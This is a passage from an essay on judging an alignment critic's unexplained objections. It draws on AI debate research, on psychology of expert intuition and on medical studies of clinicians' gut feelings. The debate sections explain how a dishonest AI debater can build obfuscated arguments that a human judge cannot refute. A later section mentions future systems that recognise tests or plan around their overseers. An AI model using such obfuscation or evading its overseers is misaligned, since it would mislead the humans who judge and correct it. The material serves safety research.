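One example uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. The honest debater says that the number has prime factors, and supports this with a test that can show a number is not prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater says that it has no prime factors, picks some number X, and makes two claims, that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which. Someone who could reliably say which at every step could factor RSA-2048, and a widely used form of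 encryption is secure because such numbers are hard to factor. The dishonest debater can also say that the honest debater's proof must contain a mistake, without saying where.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate, because a mistake in a short proof should be easy to find, so a judge might still work out who is honest. Their honest and dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart. A dishonest debater can build such an argument by choosing a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 per cent likely if it is wrong, arguing that the claim implies the answer, and repeating this many times. If the answer is wrong, the debater ends up with many plausible false claims without knowing which ones are false. An honest argument can be just as long and just as vulnerable to a single mistake.

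The honest debater may have good reasons to expect a flaw but be unable to convey them. Barnes and Christiano mention that the expectation might come from an intuition formed by seeing many examples, like that of the critic in the opening case. They think experts are justified in being 90 per cent confident far more often than they can write down an argument a layperson could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a similar gap for machines, where a computation may be short in a form that an AI can judge but far too long for the AI to write out in a form that a human can judge.

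The comparison favors the critic, though, because the honest debater in the factoring example has a proof that a flaw exists. The critic has only her feeling, so the team needs some idea of her hit rate and false-alarm rate before it can treat her as the honest party.

### Letting a probability stand in for the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the second debater no longer has to locate the error. One AI, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities. A debate runs as follows:

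1. The prover states an answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim in question is true.
2. The prover bets that this probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims that together settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other. It may, for instance, be sure that exactly one is false without knowing which.
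4. The protocol draws a set of true-or-false answers at random from these probabilities, works out what they imply for the main claim, and compares the result with the estimator's earlier probability. The prover gains points if the difference goes the way it bet, and loses points if it goes the other way. The estimator's score is the reverse.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the two repeat the process from step 2 with that subclaim as the main claim.
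6. When a subclaim is simple enough, a person judges it, and the protocol scores the estimator's last probability against that judgment.

In earlier versions of debate, the critic had to choose which subclaim to attack. Here the prover has to show that one of the estimator's probabilities is wrong, and in which direction. Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither AI can tell which. The estimator judges that exactly one is false and gives each a 10 per cent chance of being it. This is consistent with its view that the main claim is false, so the prover gains nothing from comparing the two. When the prover picks a subclaim to pursue, it will probably pick a true one, and the estimator's probability is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the error among ten further subclaims in the next round, the estimator's probability is off by at most about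 1 point. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first probability, but it gets almost nothing from this if the estimator is confident that the answer is wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about this game. Let d be the number of levels in the breakdown and ρ (rho) a measure of how fragile the argument is. Under the assumptions described below, an honest prover can expect to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. For any prover, there is also an estimator that limits the prover's average earnings to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small error. Against that estimator, a prover that is right 80 per cent of the time earns at most about 80 per cent of an honest prover's minimum expected earnings, so training should push provers towards the truth.

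The guarantee against dishonest provers holds even when they obfuscate, and the estimator needs only moderately more computation than its opponent. But that computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, so each round must have few subclaims. The proof also constructs the estimator with a procedure that uses the true answers at every step, which nobody could run in practice. It shows that a suitable estimator of modest size exists, but training would have to find one. The result also holds only on average, so a judge may still pick the wrong side in a particular debate.

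To win, the honest prover must be able to answer every subclaim that comes up. Its argument must also be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims produce only limited doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. Critics would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. In an argument with ten steps that all have to be right, ρ is 10, and a 10 per cent doubt about each step can be enough to defeat the conclusion.

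(The original 2025 theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers who have since joined as co-authors found and corrected it, and the July 2026 revision contains the repaired proof.)

An estimator can therefore cause a correct argument to be rejected if the argument is delicate enough. The protocol can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one, so it rejects both. This produces some false alarms but is meant to keep obfuscated arguments from being accepted. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future versions might require machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims, where every step must be right, and reserve the estimator for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

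The plan in the opening case looks more like a ten-step chain than a collection of drug studies. If truthfulness fails to carry over from easy questions to hard ones, nothing else in the plan makes up for it, so even moderate doubt about that step justifies serious doubt about the whole plan. The team could make the plan less fragile by adding safeguards that fail for different reasons, even without knowing where the flaw the critic senses is.

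## Psychological research on when expert intuition is accurate

A team will rarely have a long enough record of a critic's judgments to measure her hit rate and false-alarm rate, but it can still ask whether she has had the chance to become good at judging proposals. Psychologists have studied for decades how people develop accurate intuitions, and why experience sometimes makes people more confident without making them more accurate.

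### Recognising a pattern without naming it

Collins, in *Expertise*, quotes a story from the psychologist Gary Klein's book *Sources of Power*. A fire lieutenant led his crew into a one-storey house to put out what looked like a kitchen fire. The water had less effect than it should have, even on a second attempt. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong, could not say what, and ordered everyone out. As soon as they had left, the floor collapsed into a fire underneath. He had noticed that the fire was behaving oddly but had not worked out that it was burning below him.

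*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study of how fire commanders make decisions. Klein and his colleagues expected the commanders to compare two courses of action, but most thought of only one, which came to mind because the fire resembled others they had seen or imagined. They imagined carrying out the plan, changed it if they foresaw a problem, and turned to another only if they couldn't fix it.

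Herbert Simon, who studied chess players, explained this kind of skill simply: "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A cue in the situation brings back a memory that contains the answer. Simon and William Chase estimated that a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces. They tested the idea by briefly showing boards to masters and novices (Larrick and Feiler, *Expertise in Decision Making*, 2015). The masters recalled positions from real games better than the novices did, but they lost this advantage when the pieces were placed at random.

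The critic in the opening case says that the plan reminds her of others that went wrong, which may be what recognition feels like. But chess masters remember positions along with what happened next, and the critic's memory will likewise help her only if it includes how past plans turned out.

### Why people often cannot report their cues

Most adults have at least one skill they can no longer explain. A learner driver silently repeats instructions, such as checking the blind spot before changing lanes. After thousands of hours, the same driver changes lanes without thinking and may struggle to list what they look at. According to Larrick and Feiler, researchers who tried to build experts' knowledge into computer programs found that the experts' accounts of their own methods were often incomplete and sometimes wrong.

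Recent evidence suggests that people have some insight into the processes behind their judgments. In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson had proposed that people may have no direct access to these processes, so that their explanations are largely guesses made afterwards. For *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, then asked how much each of nine attributes had mattered to them. The researchers also worked out from the choices how much each attribute had actually mattered. The average correlation between the two was at least 0.80 in both studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films, where 1 would be a perfect match. Observers who saw all of a person's choices judged the importance of the attributes less accurately than the person did, which suggests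 that people were not just inferring their reasons from their own behaviour.

These people were choosing between options that the researchers had already divided into nine attributes. A critic gets no such list with a research plan, and her field may have no word for the feature that alarms her. Kahneman and Klein think that skilled judges often don't know which cues guide them, and that unskilled judges are even less likely to know. So a critic who can't explain her judgment may still be skilled, but her inability to explain it isn't evidence that she is.

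### The agreement between Kahneman and Klein

Unlike Klein, Daniel Kahneman came to the subject through failures of intuition, beginning with his own. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training using field tests and interviews. He felt he could tell how well each man would do, and he still felt this after results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. He called this the illusion of validity. Later he and Amos Tversky asked experienced researchers, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how many people various studies should include. The researchers' intuitive answers broke statistical rules they knew.

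Klein's colleagues and Kahneman's also judged expertise by different standards. Klein's colleagues usually relied on the opinions of other practitioners, so the best people in a profession set the standard. Kahneman's colleagues preferred to compare practitioners with the best prediction anyone could make from the same information. An experienced clinician can easily predict better than novices and still do worse than a simple formula. Alignment critics mostly earn their standing from their peers' opinions, which are weak evidence of how they would do on Kahneman's test.

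Kahneman and Klein spent several years looking for where they disagreed about expert intuition, and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition can develop only in a high-validity environment, where identifiable cues have a stable relation to later events. People also need to learn that relation through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. A burning building probably gives early signs that it will collapse, and experienced commanders have seen many fires. Traders can't learn to predict share prices from public information in the same way, however much they practice, because if that information reliably showed that a share would rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price.

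A high-validity environment can still be very uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but over thousands of hands they learn which bets tend to pay. An alignment critic could be skilled and still often be wrong about particular proposals, as long as the features she responds to are more common in flawed proposals and she has seen enough outcomes to learn this. If she has seen only a few outcomes, she and others could mistake a lucky run for skill.

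### What a strong feeling shows

Wrong intuitions also come from memory, and they can feel as compelling as correct ones. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? Almost everyone first thinks of 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5. About half the students at the most selective American universities answer incorrectly, as do around 90 per cent at some less selective ones.

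People sometimes answer an easier question than the one they were asked. Kahneman and Klein give the example of Julie, a student about to graduate, who could read fluently at age four. When asked to guess her average grade, most people choose one about as impressive as her early reading, though the two are only weakly related. Similarly, a critic trying to judge whether a proposal will fail might instead judge whether the researchers proposing it seem naive, or whether it belongs to a school of thought she dislikes, and she would have no way of noticing the switch.

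People's confidence depends heavily on how well the evidence fits together, even when the evidence is poor, so several weak signs that repeat each other can produce a strong conviction. Larrick and Feiler report that when people are 90 per cent confident in a prediction, they are typically right about 70 per cent of the time. Kahneman and Klein advise anyone assessing an intuition, including their own, to consider the environment and the judge's history of learning in it, and to ignore how sure the judge feels.

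The details of the history matter because people are often expert in only part of their job. Auditors may be good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the norm. They add that neither the professionals nor the people watching them can easily see where the skill stops. Kahneman worried most about professionals who have earned their confidence in one task and carry it into another where they lack the skill. For example, a financial analyst who understands a company's business may assume that he can tell whether its shares are underpriced.

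Klein put more emphasis on the ability to notice that a case is unfamiliar. Some physicians, for instance, sense that a patient fits no known category and start a deliberate search for the diagnosis. He and Kahneman agree that this can be a real skill, because the expert is detecting a departure from patterns in the outside world, whereas judging one's own intuitions means looking for patterns in one's own mind. So a team should find out what the critic's unease is about. If she means that the plan is unlike anything she has seen work, she may well be right, and the team has a reason to look more closely, though an unfamiliar plan isn't necessarily flawed.

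Structural engineers and weather forecasters often decline to answer questions outside their field. They get clear feedback on their work, their mistakes have direct consequences, and they seem to have learned the limits of their knowledge. A team has somewhat more reason to listen to a critic's objections if she sometimes says that she can't judge a proposal.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

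Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that psychologists had reached opposite conclusions about experts because they had studied different occupations. He found real expertise in occupations such as livestock judge, test pilot, astronomer, chess master, accountant and insurance analyst. He found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Experts did better at repetitive tasks with available feedback, especially when judging things that did not change, and worse when predicting human behavior.

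Alignment proposals have features of both groups. Researchers can take a training method apart and examine it at leisure. But the critic has to predict how a system that doesn't exist yet will behave, and the method will help shape that behaviour.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment "kind" if it gives accurate and reliable feedback, and "wicked" if feedback is missing or biased. His example of someone in a kind environment is a meteorologist (Learning Spy, *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*, 2015). One of his examples of a wicked environment, which Kahneman and Klein retell, involves an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease and became more confident in his intuition with every new case.

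A respected critic could be in a milder version of the physician's position, since he caused the typhoid but she doesn't cause the flaw. If teams drop the plans she dislikes, nobody learns whether they would have worked, so her influence removes the evidence that could have corrected her. She may also come to remember those plans as failures.

People may fail to learn even from prompt and honest feedback. Collins describes an experiment by Ball and colleagues (1991) in which 72 business students bid for a company 20 times and saw the result after every bid. In the usual version of this problem, the company is worth anything from $0 to $100 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 50 per cent more to the buyer. Only the owner knows the value, and sells if the bid is at least that high. The owner therefore accepts a $60 bid only if the company is worth $60 or less to him. Such a company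 is worth $30 to him on average and $45 to the buyer, who loses $15 on average. Every positive bid loses money on average, so the best bid is zero. Only 5 of the 72 students learned this. The outcomes may have misled them, since about a third of accepted bids make a profit.

An alignment researcher who tries a method on a few models faces the same difficulty with far fewer trials. The method may work for reasons that won't last, and a critic who sees it work may wrongly become less suspicious of it.

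### Experts compared with simple formulas

Kahneman's doubts about experts owed much to a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl, who reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions made by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with predictions made by simple statistical rules. The outcomes predicted included success at school, relapse and violence. The rules used only part of the information that the clinicians had, yet they predicted better in almost every study.

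*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) brought together 136 studies from psychology and medicine that compared experts' predictions with mechanical ones, meaning those made by a formula or other fixed procedure. The mechanical predictions were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. By Kahneman and Klein's count, the formulas did better in 63 of the studies, the experts did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference, so the experts did at least as well as the formulas in more than half the studies.

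Klein's side objects that most of these comparisons come from settings bound to make experts look bad. Kahneman accepts much of this. The tasks were generally noisy or very complex, and the formulas often failed too, though less often than the clinicians. The studies did not find strong, simple cues that the formulas used and the experts missed. The formulas did better partly because statistics can detect weak cues that people miss and partly because a formula gives identical cases the same answer. People often judge the same case differently on different days, which is why even a formula built to imitate one judge usually predicts better than the judge.

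A useful formula also needs a suitable list of variables, a measurable outcome, many similar past cases and conditions that won't soon change. Banks have all of these when they decide on personal loans, and have largely replaced loan officers' judgment with formulas. Alignment teams have almost none of them, so they can't replace the critic with a formula. But they should still expect less of her, because the shortage of cases with known outcomes that makes it hard to fit a formula also makes it hard for her to learn from experience.

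### Whether explaining a judgment makes it worse

Some psychologists have found that people can judge less accurately when they are asked to give reasons, so pressing a critic to explain an objection could make the critic's judgment worse. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 college students tasted and rated five strawberry jams. Before rating them, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their main subject at university. The correlation with trained experts' ratings was 0.11 for the students who analysed their reactions to the jams and 0.55 for the others.

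In a second experiment, 243 students chose among college courses. Some first analysed the reasons for their preferences, others rated every attribute of every course, and the rest did neither. The first two groups made choices that agreed less with expert opinion than the third group's did. Wilson and Schooler think that people asked for reasons focus on whatever is easy to put into words and base their decision on it. Rating every attribute harmed the choices in a different way, by making the courses seem more alike.

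The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks think people have read too much into the jam study. In the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, they point out that most of the students tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, so they may have mixed up or forgotten the tastes. In an early version, five students gave their reasons straight after each jam and agreed with the experts more closely. That sample is too small to be conclusive, but it suggests that the delay caused part of the harm from giving reasons. The students were also novices, who may have lacked the vocabulary that experienced tasters have for describing what they taste.

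Researchers have tested a related effect much more thoroughly. In 1990, Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a staged bank robbery. Some then described the robber in writing, while others listed American states and their capitals. Those who had described him picked him out of a line-up less often, by 25 percentage points. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler called this verbal overshadowing.

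In *Registered Replication Report*, Alogna and colleagues (2014) repeated the verbal overshadowing experiment twice, with 31 laboratories the first time and 22 of those laboratories the second, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *First-of-Its-Kind Registered Replication Report Examines Verbal Overshadowing Effect*. Describing the robber straight after the video, 20 minutes before seeing the line-up, reduced correct identifications by 4 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about 1 to 7). Waiting 20 minutes and writing the description just before the line-up reduced them by 16 points.

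The laboratories had run the first version with the wrong timing. In *Turning the Lens*, Schooler (2014) admits that he approved the plan without noticing that it differed from his original experiment. He regards the second result as clear proof that the effect is real, but accepts that it was smaller than he first reported. In 1990, people who described the robber were more likely both to pick an innocent man and to say wrongly that the robber was absent, but in the replications only the second error became more common.

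Remembering a face is very different from judging a research plan, and none of these participants was an expert. A study of doctors by Kulatunga-Moruzi and colleagues (2004), which Larrick and Feiler describe, is more relevant. Doctors saw photographs of skin diseases, read accurate lists of everything visible in the photographs, or read the list and then saw the photograph. Reading the list before seeing the photograph improved trainees' diagnoses but made those of family doctors and dermatologists worse, apparently because it drew their attention to features they would normally have ignored.

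None of this means a critic should avoid thinking. Some psychologists have claimed that people choose better if they are distracted while their unconscious works on the problem. In one early study, 60 per cent of distracted people picked the best of four imaginary cars, while those who had thought about the choice did no better than chance, at 25 per cent. A later experiment with almost 400 people found no benefit from distraction, however the researchers varied the task. González-Vallejo and Phillips, in *Predicting soccer matches*, reviewed a similar claim about experts who forecast football results and judged the evidence tenuous.

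The safest assumption for an alignment team is that a critic's judgment may change, and may get worse, when she tries to explain it. The team can still ask for her reasons, since a specific flaw is far more useful than a feeling, but it should record her initial judgment first.

### Which alignment judgments get feedback

Alignment critics make several kinds of judgment, and find out very different amounts about whether they were right.

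| What the critic predicts | When she finds out | How clear the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can get a current model to break its rules | Hours or days | Very clear if an attack works, less clear if none does |
| A training method will reduce a fault in a current model | Days to months | Clear, if the test really measures the fault |
| A breaker will find a plausible counterexample to a proposal | Minutes to weeks | Fairly clear, but only about the argument |
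| A method that works now will work on the next generation of models | Months to a few years | Often muddled, because developers change many things at once |
| A method will hold for systems far more capable than today's | So far, almost never | Almost no answers to learn from |

A red-teamer who attacks the safeguards of current models has nearly ideal conditions for learning. She can try dozens of attacks in a week and see immediately from the model's answer whether each one worked. After a few years, her sense that a safeguard is weak could rest on thousands of cases, and a team defending a current model should take it seriously even if she can't explain it.

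The critic in the opening case has been reading plans for fifteen years, and her feedback has probably come from counterexamples, which she or a colleague often found when she doubted a plan, as in the builder-breaker game. Practice with such quick feedback could make her very good at sensing which plans have a flaw that someone will find on paper. Her intuition would then be a good reason to search the plan for one. But a method may still work even if someone finds a plausible way it could fail, and she has had almost no chance to learn how often such methods actually fail.

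### Whether skill with current models carries over

Someone who is good at breaking today's models may not have a good feel for what will break future ones. Larrick and Feiler report that expertise seldom transfers between fields; for example, skill at escaping checkmate has nothing to do with skill at detecting fraud. The two alignment tasks are more alike than chess and fraud detection, but small differences can matter too. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters who faced a fire in a skyscraper where the heat shielding on the structural supports was unexpectedly damaged. They knew fires very well but had never had the chance to learn how that building would behave.

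Hogarth and colleagues later distinguished the setting where people acquire information from the setting where they apply it (abstract quoted in Brooker 2019, *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*). An environment is kind if the two match closely, and wicked if they don't. Red-teaming is a kind environment as long as the red-teamer is judging models like those she practised on. It becomes wicked if she uses that experience to judge systems that can recognise a test or plan around their overseers in ways her practice models could not.

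How much of a red-teamer's intuition carries over to future systems probably depends on what she has learned. Some of her cues may be superficial, such as phrasings that confuse a particular family of models, and could be useless within a year. Others may reflect causes that persist, such as the tendency of a strong search to exploit whatever its score fails to measure. Larrick and Feiler note that expert physicists sort problems by the underlying principle, while novices sort them by surface features such as an inclined plane. A red-teamer's intuition about future systems similarly deserves more weight if it follows underlying causes, but a critic who can't report her cues can't show which kind she is using.

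In *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will end in catastrophe, Yudkowsky argued against trying to solve alignment by hiring celebrated geniuses from other fields. He warned that people who have proved their talent where feedback is tight might not do equally great work without it. This fits the research on expertise well, and it applies to a star red-teamer as much as to a mathematician. But it doesn't favour the veteran theorist either, because someone who has spent fifteen years without tight feedback has not shown that she can work well without it. Yudkowsky's own intuitions about far more capable systems developed under the same conditions.

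These conditions can improve as developers train more capable models, because each new model lets people check earlier predictions about it. A critic who writes down beforehand which methods will stop working on the next model and which will keep working can learn from the result within months. That result will cover only one step up in capability, and she will still have to guess how far the lesson extends.

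## Medical studies of the feeling that something is wrong

Doctors and nurses sometimes feel that something is wrong with a patient before they can say what. Medical researchers have asked them to record, before anyone knew the outcome, whether each patient gave them this feeling. The researchers then checked what happened to every patient, so they could calculate hit rates and false-alarm rates, which an alignment team lacks for its critics.

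### Alarm after a reassuring examination

Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012), in *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children*, analysed 3,890 visits by sick children to family doctors and community paediatricians in Flanders, Belgium. At the end of each visit, before any test results came back, the doctor recorded a clinical impression of whether the illness was serious, based on the child's history and the examination. The doctor also recorded whether they had a gut feeling, defined as an intuition that something was wrong even if they were unsure why. A doctor could therefore record that a child's illness did not seem serious but that something still felt wrong, which is very close to an unexplained objection.

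The doctors' clinical impression was that 3,369 of the children were not seriously ill. Six of these children later spent at least a day in hospital with a serious infection such as pneumonia. The doctors had a gut feeling that something was wrong with two of the six, and with 44 of the other 3,363. The hit rate was therefore 33 per cent and the false-alarm rate 1.3 per cent, which gives a likelihood ratio of 25.5.

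Even with such a strong ratio, only 2 of the 46 alarms were correct, or about 4 per cent. Without taking the doctor's feeling into account, the odds of a serious infection were 6 to 3,363, or roughly 1 to 560. Multiplying these odds by 25.5 gives only 1 to 22. An alarm would need a ratio of about 560 to make a serious infection as likely as not. Acting on the feeling would still have been sensible, because it would have required 23 extra checks for each infection caught, and a missed infection can kill a child.

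Alignment proposals presumably fail far more often than children with coughs have sepsis. If 30 per cent of proposals fail, an objection with a likelihood ratio of 25.5 would raise the chance of failure to 92 per cent. The medical case is a closer comparison when a critic warns of something rare, such as a routine change to a well-tested safeguard causing a disaster. Even an excellent critic will usually be wrong about such a warning, but the team may still want to check it.

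The Belgian ratio is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 7.9 to 82. It would have been about 38 if the doctors had felt uneasy about one more of the six children, and about 13 if they had felt uneasy about one fewer.

Van den Bruel and colleagues also examined what set off the feeling. By far the most important common trigger was a parent saying that this illness was different from the child's earlier ones, which multiplied the odds of a gut feeling by 36. Convulsions, weight loss and a child who would not laugh also made it more likely, but a high temperature did not. Together, the recorded features explained only about a third of the variation in whether doctors had the feeling.

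### What the feeling adds to the recorded signs

A larger English study was much less encouraging. Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018), in *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, followed 8,394 children with coughs and other respiratory infections. The doctor or nurse filled in a long form on each child's symptoms and examination, then answered yes or no to whether their gut feeling was that "something is wrong". They answered yes for 20 per cent of the children.

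Of the children who caused alarm, 1.8 per cent went into hospital over the next 30 days, compared with 0.7 per cent of the others. The odds ratio, which is the odds of admission after an alarm divided by the odds without one, was 2.47. When Turnbull and colleagues adjusted for other facts about the child, such as age, asthma, wheezing and skin drawn in around the ribs with each breath, the ratio fell to 1.11, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.89. The feeling therefore added no detectable predictive value to those facts. It seems to have been largely a summary of what the clinician had just written down. For example, clinicians had heard crackling in the lungs of 53 per cent of the children who alarmed them and only 10 per cent of the rest.

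Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues (2019), in *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, studied 162 feverish children in the emergency department of a children's hospital in Riga, Latvia. Of these children, 46 had serious bacterial infections. When the doctors had a gut feeling that something was wrong, they were usually right. They had this feeling about 23 of the 46 infected children, but in 21 of those 23 cases they had also noted a standard warning sign such as drowsiness or fast breathing.

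Results for adults are similar. Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value*, asked 155 Spanish family doctors about 1,487 patients with a new complaint. The doctors felt alarm in 22 per cent of consultations. Two months later, 12 per cent of the patients in those consultations had a new diagnosis of cancer or another serious disease.

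| Study | Patients with the serious outcome | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van den Bruel and colleagues, children judged not seriously ill | 0.2% | 33% | 1.3% | 25.5 | 4% |
| Turnbull and colleagues, before adjustment | 0.9% | 38% | 20% | 1.9 | 2% |
| Oliva-Fanlo and colleagues, after two months | 4.6% | 59% | 21% | 2.8 | 12% |
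| Urbane and colleagues | 28% | 50% | 16% | 3.1 | 55% |

Most of the alarms in Riga were correct and nearly all of those in Belgium were false, although the Belgian doctors' feeling had a likelihood ratio eight times as high. The difference comes from the base rate. Someone who knew only how often each group's alarms were correct would wrongly conclude that the Riga doctors' feeling was more informative.

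The Belgian and English figures mostly measure different things. The Belgian figures cover only cases where the feeling contradicted the doctor's own assessment. The English clinicians could answer yes for any reason, and many of the children who alarmed them were visibly ill. The feeling adds no information when it only repeats what the examination has already shown.

Turnbull and colleagues also used a definition close to the Belgian one, picking out 242 children whom the clinician had rated as only mildly ill but still had a gut feeling about. The odds ratio for admission was 1.26 (confidence interval 0.38 to 4.13). This conflicts with the Belgian result, because the whole interval lies below the lowest plausible Belgian ratio. But at the average rate only two or three of those 242 children would have gone into hospital, so both estimates depend on a handful of cases. The studies also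 counted different outcomes: confirmed serious infections in the Belgian one, and any admission for a respiratory infection, including croup and viral wheeze, in the English one. It is therefore still unclear whether alarm is informative after a reassuring examination, and the Belgian ratio is probably too high to rely on.

These studies suggest that an alignment team should ask the critic whether she objects because of weaknesses she can see in the plan or despite finding none. If the team already knows about the weaknesses, her feeling probably adds little. If she has looked for the usual faults, found none and still expects the plan to fail, she may be responding to something that isn't on anyone's list of known faults.

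In the Riga study, doctors' sense of reassurance, a feeling that the child's illness would pass by itself, was more informative than their sense of alarm. They reported reassurance for 46 children, of whom 44 had no serious bacterial infection, and the likelihood ratio for not having one was 8.8. They reported neither feeling for at least 74 of the 162 children, so the absence of alarm did not always mean reassurance. A team could likewise ask a critic who raises no objection whether she expects the plan to work.

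### Nurses' worry on hospital wards

Nurses spend far more time with hospital patients than doctors do, and their worry has been easier to study in large numbers. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, had nurses on four wards of the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota score their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of every shift and whenever their worry changed. A score of 2 or more meant that the nurse thought the patient was getting worse. The study covered 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one shift).

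On an average day a patient had a 0.15 per cent chance of moving to intensive care. In the 24 hours after a nurse gave a worry score of 3 or 4, the chance was 2.6 per cent (likelihood ratio 17.8). After a score of 4, the highest, it was 5.8 per cent (likelihood ratio 40.4). These nurses gave useful information by rating how worried they were, which a critic does not do by merely sounding certain. But even after a score of 4, about 94 per cent of patients did not go to intensive care within a day.

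Transfer to intensive care is a narrow test of whether a nurse was right, because doctors can often treat a deteriorating patient on the ward. Romero-Brufau and colleagues therefore had three reviewers examine the records of 492 alarms without seeing the nurse's score. The reviewers confirmed 77 per cent of the alarms, meaning that at least two of them thought the patient was deteriorating significantly and would have benefited from a doctor's visit. So a nurse's alarms could be mostly right by the reviewers' standard even if most of them were wrong as predictions of transfer. A critic's record would depend just as heavily on whether "failure" means a flaw that the team had to repair or a method that never worked.

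The Mayo nurses may have had explicit reasons for many of their scores, and Romero-Brufau and colleagues could not separate intuition from analysis. Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, reviewed 18 studies of what makes nurses worry, found 37 signs and sorted them into ten groups. The signs included noisy breathing, a change of colour, restlessness and a patient's own feeling of impending doom. One group was knowing that something is wrong without a rationale. Nurses described this in interviews, but it was absent from all five studies that analysed actual calls for help made out of worry. Perhaps nurses can usually name a sign by the time they call, or feel they have to name one.

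Researchers have tried to turn these signs into checklists that anyone can use. Zhao, Zhao and Liu (2024), in *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition*, describe a scale on which nurses rate nine features, such as a patient's gaze and skin colour, from 0 to 2. Sebat, Sebat and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients*, compared eight simple bedside observations, including cold skin, laboured breathing and a fingertip that stays pale after someone presses it, with a widely used score based mainly on vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure. Given one patient who died within 24 hours and one who didn't, the observations ranked the dying patient as sicker 79 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the score. The researchers fitted and tested their model on the same 4,581 patients, so the advantage may be smaller elsewhere. All the patients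 were also already ill enough that someone had called an emergency team.

These results suggest that what experts call intuition is partly their noticing signs that nobody had put on the form. If a team can get the critic to identify such signs in research plans, it can look for them in plans she has never read.

*Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nurses' concern improves predictions based on vital signs. Concern was measured by how often hospital computers recorded nurses checking on a patient, since worried nurses tend to check more often. The study used data from intensive care units across the United States to predict deaths and cardiac arrests at least 12 hours ahead. A standard vital-signs score caught 24 per cent of these events, and 12 per cent of its alarms were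 correct. The frequency of checks caught 23 per cent, with 19 per cent of alarms correct. A model that used both caught 28 per cent, with 26 per cent of alarms correct.

Nurses' behaviour therefore seems to carry information that the vital signs lack. The comparison makes the combined model look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers fitted it to patient data, while the vital-signs score used a fixed cut-off. Nurses may also check a patient more often because a doctor has told them to, in which case the extra checks partly reflect the doctor's concern.

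### When the alarm changes the outcome

An alarm's accuracy is difficult to measure if people act on it. When a Mayo nurse's worry rose to 4 during a shift, the nurse called a doctor or other senior clinician 98 per cent of the time. The staff who then decided whether to move the patient to intensive care could have heard about the nurse's worry, so some of the transfers that counted as correct predictions may have happened partly because the nurse had persuaded them.

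*Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer* (Friedemann Smith et al., 2020) combined four studies in which family doctors had recorded a suspicion or gut feeling. The odds of a cancer diagnosis were 4.24 times as high when the doctor had such a feeling. But patients who worry their doctor also have more tests, which could account for some of the difference. In one of the studies, from Norway, doctors investigated 89.5 per cent of the patients about whom they had a gut feeling and 30.6 per cent of the others.

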